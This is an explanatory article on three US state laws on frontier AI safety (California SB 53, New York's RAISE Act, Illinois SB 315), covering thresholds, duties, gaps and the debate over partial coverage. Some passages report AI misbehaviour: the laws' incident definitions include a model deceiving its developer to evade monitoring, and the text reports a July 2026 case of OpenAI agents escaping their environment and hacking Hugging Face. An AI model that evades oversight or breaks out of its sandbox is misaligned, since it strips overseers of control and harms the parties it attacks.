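# Whether state AI safety laws can limit risks from developers and users they do not cover

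## What the state laws require and whom they bind

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence models, but Congress has not passed an equivalent. The state laws address large general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents, and a narrow range of very severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They impose duties on the companies that train the models.

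Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It is the milder successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the first version and replaced it with a text close to California's. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

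Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but its heaviest duties begin on January 1, 2028. The three laws share so much wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national compliance standard.

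All three laws work mainly by disclosure. None bans dangerous models, sets a maximum level of risk, or requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a model. A large developer writes and publishes its own safety plan and must then follow it, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But how strict the law is for a given company depends a good deal on what that company chose to put in its plan.

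### What the laws require

The three statutes use the same basic terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model. The statutes place most of their duties on large frontier developers, which are those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

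Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk, which all three laws define in the same words. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

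On a plain reading, the definition's clause on cyberattacks does not cover attacks carried out under human oversight, however much damage they do. This would exclude a break-in in which a criminal directs a model and checks each step.

The central document is the frontier AI framework, a published plan in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the model's trained numerical parameters) from theft, and how it manages risks from models that it runs only internally. The company picks its own capability thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. New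 York's wording is slightly more demanding, since it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when or before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report only has to give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, by default every three months.

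Then come incident reports, which all frontier developers owe. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and the model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

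The threshold for the first kind is high. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone, the theft is not a reportable incident, even though someone with no duties under these laws now has the model.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports stay out of public records. The public gets only a yearly summary without names, which California's emergency office must produce from January 2027 and the other two states must produce from later dates.

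Whistleblower protection differs more from state to state. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learns the same facts must rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

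The Illinois General Assembly used the same narrow term, but it also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares New York's law with SB 53 and notes that New York's has no whistleblower section.

Only Illinois requires audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the statute, the auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied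 with the rules on frameworks and model reports, and how good its internal controls are. The report's required contents do not include a judgment on whether the model is safe or the framework adequate. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models".

The enacted texts compare as follows.

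| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP, later training included | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million revenue in previous calendar year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
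| Report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same; summaries must be machine-readable |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
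| Registration with the state | No | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Penalty for failing to register | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

The March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster explains, so older summaries give outdated figures. For the smallest company liable to a fine, with revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, though a company could commit several violations. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and New York and Illinois expressly bar private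 lawsuits over violations of their Acts.

### How SB 53 decides who is covered

The definitions in SB 53 work as a series of tests, and the other two states repeat them almost word for word.

The model must first be a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Size does not matter at this stage, so a system that only predicts protein structures would probably not qualify even if its training had used enormous amounts of computation.

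The next test is the compute threshold: training must have taken more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. If the company instead trains two models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, neither is a frontier model, because the test applies to each model separately.

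SB 53 has no rule for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so passes on abilities at much lower cost. Its definition of a frontier model does not mention the computation that went into the "teacher" model. According to a law firm's client alert on JD Supra, the December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered frontier models and any models distilled from them at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment dropped the provision on distilled models.

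A person becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a frontier model, provided that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold. A person who has started training can therefore qualify months before the model exists.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Revenue unrelated to AI counts, so a laboratory inside a large retail or advertising group qualifies as soon as it starts training a frontier model. A young company with billions of dollars in investment but few customers does not qualify. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large only in January 2027.

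Under SB 53, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as large developers, make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the whistleblower rules. It does not have to have a framework or send the state summaries of internal risk. It also faces no civil penalty, because the Act's only penalty clause applies to "A large frontier developer that fails" to comply. The penalty provisions in New York and Illinois are also limited to large developers. A small frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law in all three states, but none of the three Acts lets the attorney general fine it.

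Retaliation claims are the one exception to this leniency. A covered employee in California can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and seek an injunction, and the court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. Once the employee shows that protected activity contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

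The laws mostly do not apply to a covered company's smaller models. The company's framework must address its frontier models, it must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, and it must report incidents only when they involve frontier models. SB 53 and SB 315 add that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with models below the threshold. So a company can publish a full risk assessment for its flagship model and none for a smaller model released the same week.

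The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has its own, broader definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a frontier developer's foundation models and not only its frontier models. A safety employee who warns the attorney general about a smaller model is therefore protected in California, even though the company does not have to report on that model to the state. The equivalent section of the Illinois law uses the narrower definition.

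The California Legislature drew these lines deliberately, to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged in its findings that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, when "additional legislation may be needed". The Act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with a first report due by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that California lawmakers had introduced further AI bills, some on independent oversight of frontier developers.

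### Who is left out

A developer is covered if at least one of the three laws places a duty on it. Everyone else is uncovered, either because the text excludes them or because the text reaches them but practical obstacles prevent enforcement. The difference matters because a legislature can fix an exclusion by amending a definition, but that does little about a company that ignores the state.

The text of the three laws excludes developers whose models all stay at or below 10^26 FLOP, whatever their revenue. A company with $100 billion in sales that trains only smaller models has no duties under any of the laws, and neither does a start-up that distills a capable model from someone else's. The laws do cover frontier developers below the revenue line, but their text does not allow fines against these developers for breaching the duties to publish and report.

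Foreign developers are the main group that the laws cover on paper but may not reach in practice. SB 53 neither exempts them nor limits its coverage to companies in California, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply beyond the state's borders. New York's law covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris meets that condition if it offers its frontier model to New Yorkers, and its worldwide revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. But it is difficult to make a company with no staff or assets in the United States file a framework or pay a penalty. Foreign developers below the compute threshold are not covered, and neither are domestic ones.

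SB 53 is better read as leaving out people who modify open-weight models, unless they use more than 10^26 FLOP themselves. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, so a developer who publishes a frontier model's weights has deployed it and owes a transparency report. Someone who then removes the model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning may well have a frontier model, because the computation counted for a model includes the original training run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation that the person has used or intends to use, and the modifier has used almost none. The Illinois definition is worded more loosely, which leaves slightly more room to argue that it covers modifiers.

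The original developer may still have to report an incident that involves an altered copy of its model. Governor Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. The amended statute has no such sentence, but the memorandum suggests that the governor expected any report to come from the company that trained the model, which may know very little about what happened.

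The text of the laws also does not cover businesses that deploy models trained by others. A bank that builds a customer service agent on a frontier model, or a hospital that uses one to draft notes, has not trained a model and so is not a frontier developer. The registration sections in New York and Illinois impose a daily penalty on "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a filed disclosure statement. Neither law defines "large frontier model", and read alone, the penalty provision could apply to the bank. However, only large frontier developers have a duty to file, so a court would probably limit the penalty to them.

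New York also exempts the research consortium Empire AI, as well as the state's accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. California and Illinois have no such exemptions. The New York and Illinois laws appear not to cover public agencies that train their own models, since both describe a "person" in terms of individuals, companies and nongovernmental organizations.

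None of the three laws imposes duties on users, including those who set out to do harm. Someone who asks a frontier model for help with a nerve agent does not violate SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though the request may be a crime under other statutes, which all three leave in force. The laws affect such a person only through the developer, whose framework must cover weapons assistance as a catastrophic risk. If the same person runs a model from a developer below the threshold, nobody involved has a duty under the three laws.

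## The case that the laws leave the main danger untouched

The most common objection to these laws is that they bind the most careful companies and leave the danger from everyone else untouched. Governor Newsom made an early version of it when he vetoed SB 1047, a year before he signed SB 53. Trade associations, investors, legal scholars and AI safety advocates have since made their own versions, which differ in substance.

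### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than SB 53 does. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for harm caused by a model could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense.

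Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security" about the state's control of AI, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

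Newsom still supported regulating AI. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

SB 53 does little to meet Newsom's objection to SB 1047. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most duties, and has no rule for specialized models. If SB 1047 risked creating a false sense of security for the reason Newsom gave, so does SB 53. Newsom may have signed it because its duties are milder, so a misplaced threshold would do less harm.

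### The argument, premise by premise

In its strongest form, the argument is that dangerous abilities spread beyond the developers that the laws cover. Anyone who wants to cause harm will pick the least restricted model capable of it, and a state cannot reach that model or the people behind it. Meanwhile, the laws impose costs on companies that were already taking precautions. If all of this is true, the laws burden careful companies without reducing the risk.

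Trade groups warned from the start that dangerous abilities could spread to smaller and cheaper models. In a coalition letter, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) called SB 1047 both too broad and too narrow, because smaller or weaker models can present much greater risks than larger ones. In another, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) warned that cheaper and more efficient models could go on causing critical harms "unchecked". By 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can match the abilities of large ones, in a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also described how a threshold can miss smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training.

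The best evidence for Newsom's point about specialized models predates all of these bills. In 2022 researchers modified an AI system designed to find new drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The committee's staff cited the experiment in a discussion of the risks of frontier models, but the system was a narrow drug-design tool. It would not have met SB 53's requirement that a model be general-purpose, and it almost certainly would have fallen below the compute threshold too. Someone would still have to make the molecules before they could be used as weapons.

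The premise about malicious users rests largely on open-weight models. Someone refused by one model can try another, and if a model's weights are published, can remove its safeguards in private. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter post that defends open models, argued that prohibiting them "won't stop the bad guys from gaining access", since several major laboratories around the world release them. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, writes that safety proposals often assume that one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens next. Nobody has that control once the weights are released. California lawmakers recognized this in 2025, when they drafted a clause on developers' ability to shut down their models and applied it only to developers who still controlled the model.

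But the premise holds only if the unrestricted model can give real help with a weapon. If only the newest covered models can, an attacker gains nothing by switching to a weaker one.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that no open-source developer can keep its model out of a particular state, because users can easily get around such a ban. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, they worried that honest developers would face liability in states where those developers do no business, which the two think the Constitution forbids. The same fact also supports the critics' premise, because New York will struggle to keep out a model if the model's own developer can't.

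Perault and Ramaswamy also gave the fullest account of the costs. They wrote that protocols, disclosures and audits may be a small burden for a company with hundreds of lawyers but a significant one for a start-up with none. They cited a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones.

This part of the case was made in September 2025 about earlier proposals, and it fits the enacted laws badly. The revenue test in the final laws spares most start-ups these costs, which now fall mainly on companies that can easily afford them. The argument still holds for staff time, because staff who assess hypothetical catastrophes have less time for routine safety problems that affect more people.

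### A formula for the disagreement

Some critics conclude from these premises that the laws miss part of the risk. Others make the much stronger claims that the laws fail to lower total risk or even raise it. People often confuse these three claims, and a formula helps distinguish them.

Let *s* be the share of total risk that covered developers account for, *r* the fraction by which a law cuts that share, and *d* the fraction of the averted risk that reappears elsewhere. Then:

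**proportional fall in total risk = s × r × (1 − d)**

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are illustrative. Suppose total risk is 100 units and covered developers account for 60 of them (*s* = 0.6). The law cuts the risk from those developers by a fifth (*r* = 0.2), which averts 12 units. Some users and projects then move to uncovered models, which adds back a quarter of that reduction (*d* = 0.25), or 3 units. Total risk falls by 9 units, or 9%.

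The table changes one value at a time and keeps the other two as they are in the example.

| Claim | Value changed | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | None | Falls by 9% |
| Most of the danger lies with uncovered developers | s = 0.1 | Falls by 1.5% |
| The duties barely change what covered companies do | r = 0.02 | Falls by 0.9% |
| All the averted risk reappears elsewhere | d = 1 | No change |
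| More risk appears elsewhere than the law averts | d = 1.5 | Rises by 6% |

The share *s* measures risk, not the number of developers. Five companies could account for most of the danger or very little of it, and their share will shrink if dangerous abilities spread, even if the law and the companies stay the same.

### Missing some of the risk

This claim is true as long as *s* is below 1, which nobody seriously disputes. In the example, 40 units of risk would remain even if a law removed all the risk from covered developers without displacing any.

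Newsom's remark about smaller models supports this case, as do most of the trade groups' letters. The Chamber of Commerce coalition wanted SB 53 to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The coalition could cite the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, which concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. A frontier law can also be broader than California's. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and lets regulators designate smaller ones that pose a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

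The complaint looks odd, however, because lawmakers narrowed the bill in response to opponents who had called it too narrow. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but not extend it to poorly resourced developers without the Legislature's approval. The coalition criticized that limit, and in the same letter warned against giving the attorney general unchecked authority over who was covered. By September, lawmakers had removed the power altogether and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They made these changes to address opponents' concerns, according to a second Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

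They may still be right about smaller models. But a gap in coverage is a reason to extend a law or add another one, not to oppose it, unless the law also does nothing useful or does harm where it applies.

### Failing to lower total risk

Total risk stays about the same only if *s* or *r* is close to 0, or *d* is close to 1. People who disagree about most other things argue that *r* is low.

Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that procedural duties make anyone safer. They wrote that under such a law, a malicious developer could easily offer harmful technology as long as it also built a compliance department. They added that no provision of New York's RAISE Act strengthened protection against unsafe or harmful use. This was unfair to the version they were discussing, because a clause they quote required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. Their description fits the amended act better,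 since New York has replaced that text with one modeled on California's disclosure rules.

Many safety advocates also think *r* is low, but they want stricter laws. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the law for lacking a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, a minimum standard for those commitments, and any power to act in an emergency. A company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it does not consider the risk important. ARI also argues that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. That is slightly too strong, because a company must keep any promise in its framework to reduce such a risk. But it can also rewrite the framework and publish the change.

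ARI still called SB 53 a good first step, so its criticism implies that *r* is small but not zero. It also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough". The Illinois audits will address part of the problem from 2028, but they will not make the commitments stricter.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the original bill, SB 1047, said that Newsom should have accepted the original. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,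 2026).

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 might have covered the hack, because it counted losses of control that damaged property as well as those that caused death or injury. The case weighs against the view that the danger lies mainly with uncovered developers, since OpenAI was covered and the law failed because its duties were too narrow. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written by a commentator who favors much stronger rules, endorsed AB 1, a December 2026 bill, on the ground that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

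### Raising total risk

A law can increase total risk if *d* is above 1. In the example with *d* at 1.5, the law averts 12 units of risk and 18 appear elsewhere. That could happen if work moved from a laboratory with strong safeguards to one with weak safeguards, or if users left a service that monitors misuse for a model that nobody monitors.

Industry groups often predict displacement, but they seldom explain how it would increase the danger. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told California lawmakers that the vague terms of SB 53 could push critical AI development out of the state or abroad. CCIA (2024) warned in its request for a veto of SB 1047 that investment would go to technology hubs elsewhere in the United States and abroad, and that state revenues would fall. Those are mostly economic losses for California, and a model does not become more dangerous because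 its developer moves to Texas. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a related worry about a "regulatory cliff", where a company that crosses the threshold takes on many duties at once and so may prefer to stay just below it.

People who fear losing ground to China argue that displacement would be dangerous because, if state rules slow American laboratories, the lead could pass to an adversary whose models no American regulator supervises. At a House hearing in September 2025, when more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, Thierer compared a patchwork of state AI laws to "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). At the same hearing, Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argued in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) that laboratories cannot afford a separate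 training run for each state, so one state's rules on training would change the model that everyone gets. He also cites AI's role in lowering the barriers to bioweapons, and concludes that only the federal government should handle such a threat.

This argument applies poorly to the three enacted laws. They don't tell anyone how to train a model, so a laboratory can comply with all three using one training run and a set of documents. A *d* above 1 is easier to imagine for SB 1047, which would have imposed duties before training and banned some releases, or for the combined effect of hundreds of state laws.

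False reassurance could also raise risk, even if no one moves. Legislators may believe they have dealt with the problem and put off further rules. Employees may believe the law protects them when it doesn't, which Winshell criticizes as an "illusion" of whistleblower protection. Contractors are one example, because the July draft of SB 53 covered them but lawmakers later took them out. If a law averts nothing, *r* is 0 and the formula gives no change in risk, whatever the value of *d*, yet people who relax because of that law may be in more danger. The formula also gives no change for a law whose paperwork drives developers away without making any of them safer. Anyone making either argument needs to add a separate term for the harm.

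Those who expect state laws to do harm usually want Congress and the states to divide the work differently. Perault, Ramaswamy and Frazier would have Congress govern the development of models, while states punish harmful uses such as fraud. Rules on use would at least apply directly to malicious users, who have no duties under the three state laws. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thinks regulation has to come earlier, because once a developer has built a dangerous system, nobody can enforce limits on how people use it.

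## The case that partial coverage still lowers risk

Defenders of the state laws accept that most developers, and nearly everyone who might misuse a model, fall outside them. They think regulating a few companies is still worthwhile. New dangerous abilities tend to appear at those companies first, and some of the worst risks arise inside them, whatever outsiders do. A narrow law also gives governments information they need for broader ones, and it has a better chance of passing.

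### New abilities appear at a few companies first

The most advanced AI systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, and only five to ten American firms build them, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. If a model is ever able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the first one will probably come from one of these firms, and for a while no other developer will have one. During that time, a law that covers only these firms would cover every model with that ability.

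The extra time matters only if somebody uses it. Suppose a covered company finds in January that its newest model has such an ability, and releases the model with safeguards in April. In October, an uncovered developer publishes a model with the same ability. The company found the danger nine months ahead, but the public may learn of it only in April, when the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment. Even then, the company may redact details to protect public safety. The state might learn of the danger a little earlier from the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

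The safeguards on the first model delay the danger until October. If companies that sell synthetic DNA need five months to tighten their screening of orders, they finish in September, just before then. If they need two years, the safeguards do little after October.

Even a short lead has some value, because it recurs with each new model. By October the leading companies may have a newer model with other dangerous abilities, and the same duties would apply to it. The older abilities would remain available to developers and users the laws don't cover. On this argument, the laws limit dangers most when they are new and less as they spread.

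### Risks that arise inside the companies

Some harms can occur without any outside user. A company may use a model internally to write code or do research for months before anyone else has access to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited this as a reason to require confidential summaries from large developers, since the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The frameworks must also address the possibility that a model evades the company's oversight. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) connects this requirement to growing concern about systems that evade the controls on them.

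The critics' point about substitution is weak for these dangers. A criminal who can't get help from one model can try another, but if a laboratory prevents its own model from escaping, no open-weight model will escape in its place. In the formula for total risk, *d* is therefore close to 0, unless the law drives the laboratory's work to a less careful developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe failures that rules about individual models would not cover. A company might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens works with a weaker model that has it.

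People the law doesn't cover could also steal a model from a company it does cover. When that company keeps its model's weights secure, it reduces the risk from people who have no duties of their own. SB 53 helps only partly. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't mention algorithmic secrets.

The Hugging Face break-in showed that a leading company like OpenAI can lose control of its own systems. This risk justifies putting duties on these companies, but the duties have to match the ways in which things go wrong. The incident is also a problem for the laws' defenders, because state officials said SB 53 did not require a report of it.

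### Why regulate companies instead of models or uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research, determine whether it has duties. They contrast this with rules for particular models and rules for particular uses.

They object to model-based rules on the grounds that nobody has found a good measure of a dangerous model. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous behavior, such as harmful deception, but developers would then have a reason not to look for such behavior.

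Rules on use have the opposite problem of reaching far too many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. Users also can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and a rule about use makes little sense if the model is blackmailing its user. This is a good reply to critics who want states to punish only harmful uses, at least where the danger comes from the model itself.

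Companies change more slowly than models and are easier for legislators to track. Financial regulators often oversee companies rather than individual products, because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Drug regulators approve individual products, but a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A company might split itself up to stay below the threshold, but courts have long experience with this tactic, and the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

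SB 53 follows this model only in part. It combines a compute threshold with a company test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. But its company test measures revenue, so a start-up with few customers can escape the heavier duties even if it spends enough on research to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. Most of the law's duties also concern a company's frontier models rather than its activities as a whole.

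They also address the objection that their approach covers too little. They concede that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think it would still be necessary, because the firms with the most powerful systems would continue to create risks. For the remaining risks, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". In their view, strict limits on who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international coordination. They would rather see heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

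That concession is the most useful part of the paper for judging the state laws, because it distinguishes incomplete coverage from having no effect. The same distinction applies to bank regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Smaller banks still fail, but that hardly shows that supervising the big ones is pointless. The comparison is imperfect, because a small bank can usually do only limited damage to the financial system, whereas a small developer's model could contribute to a catastrophe as large as any if it had dangerous enough abilities.

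### How the California Report would set a threshold

In the California Report, written by the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what a rule is for and then choose a threshold that fits. They describe four kinds of threshold, each with its own weaknesses.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Aim it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
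| The developer | Number of employees | Sparing small companies | Misses small companies with influential models |
| The cost of development | Training computation | Cheap, early screening | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updating |
| The model's test results | Skill at finding software flaws | Preventing misuse | Available only after training, and it is unclear which tests to trust |
| The effect on society | Number of commercial users | Limiting large-scale harm | Available only after release, and hard to measure for open models |

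A threshold must also work in practice. Developers need to know early whether a rule applies to them, people need to agree on how to measure the quantity it uses, and outsiders should be able to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if companies alone decide whether they are covered, many may do nothing, as happened under an earlier AI rule in New York.

They conclude that "generic" thresholds based on the developer are mostly undesirable because they could miss a company like DeepSeek and catch a huge firm that is only experimenting with AI. Trade groups quoted this passage against SB 53, with some justification. The law imposes no duties on a huge firm until it starts to train a frontier model, but it could still miss a company like DeepSeek.

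Neither the report nor the entity-based paper supports a revenue test, though they seem to disagree about developer thresholds. The report objects to customary business measures that ignore how the AI industry works, while Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a measure specific to that industry, spending on AI. The best argument for a revenue test is that it is practical, since accountants already measure revenue and a company knows last year's figure before it has to comply. The test is therefore useful for exempting small firms, though it is a poor way to identify dangerous ones.

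### Disclosure as evidence for later laws

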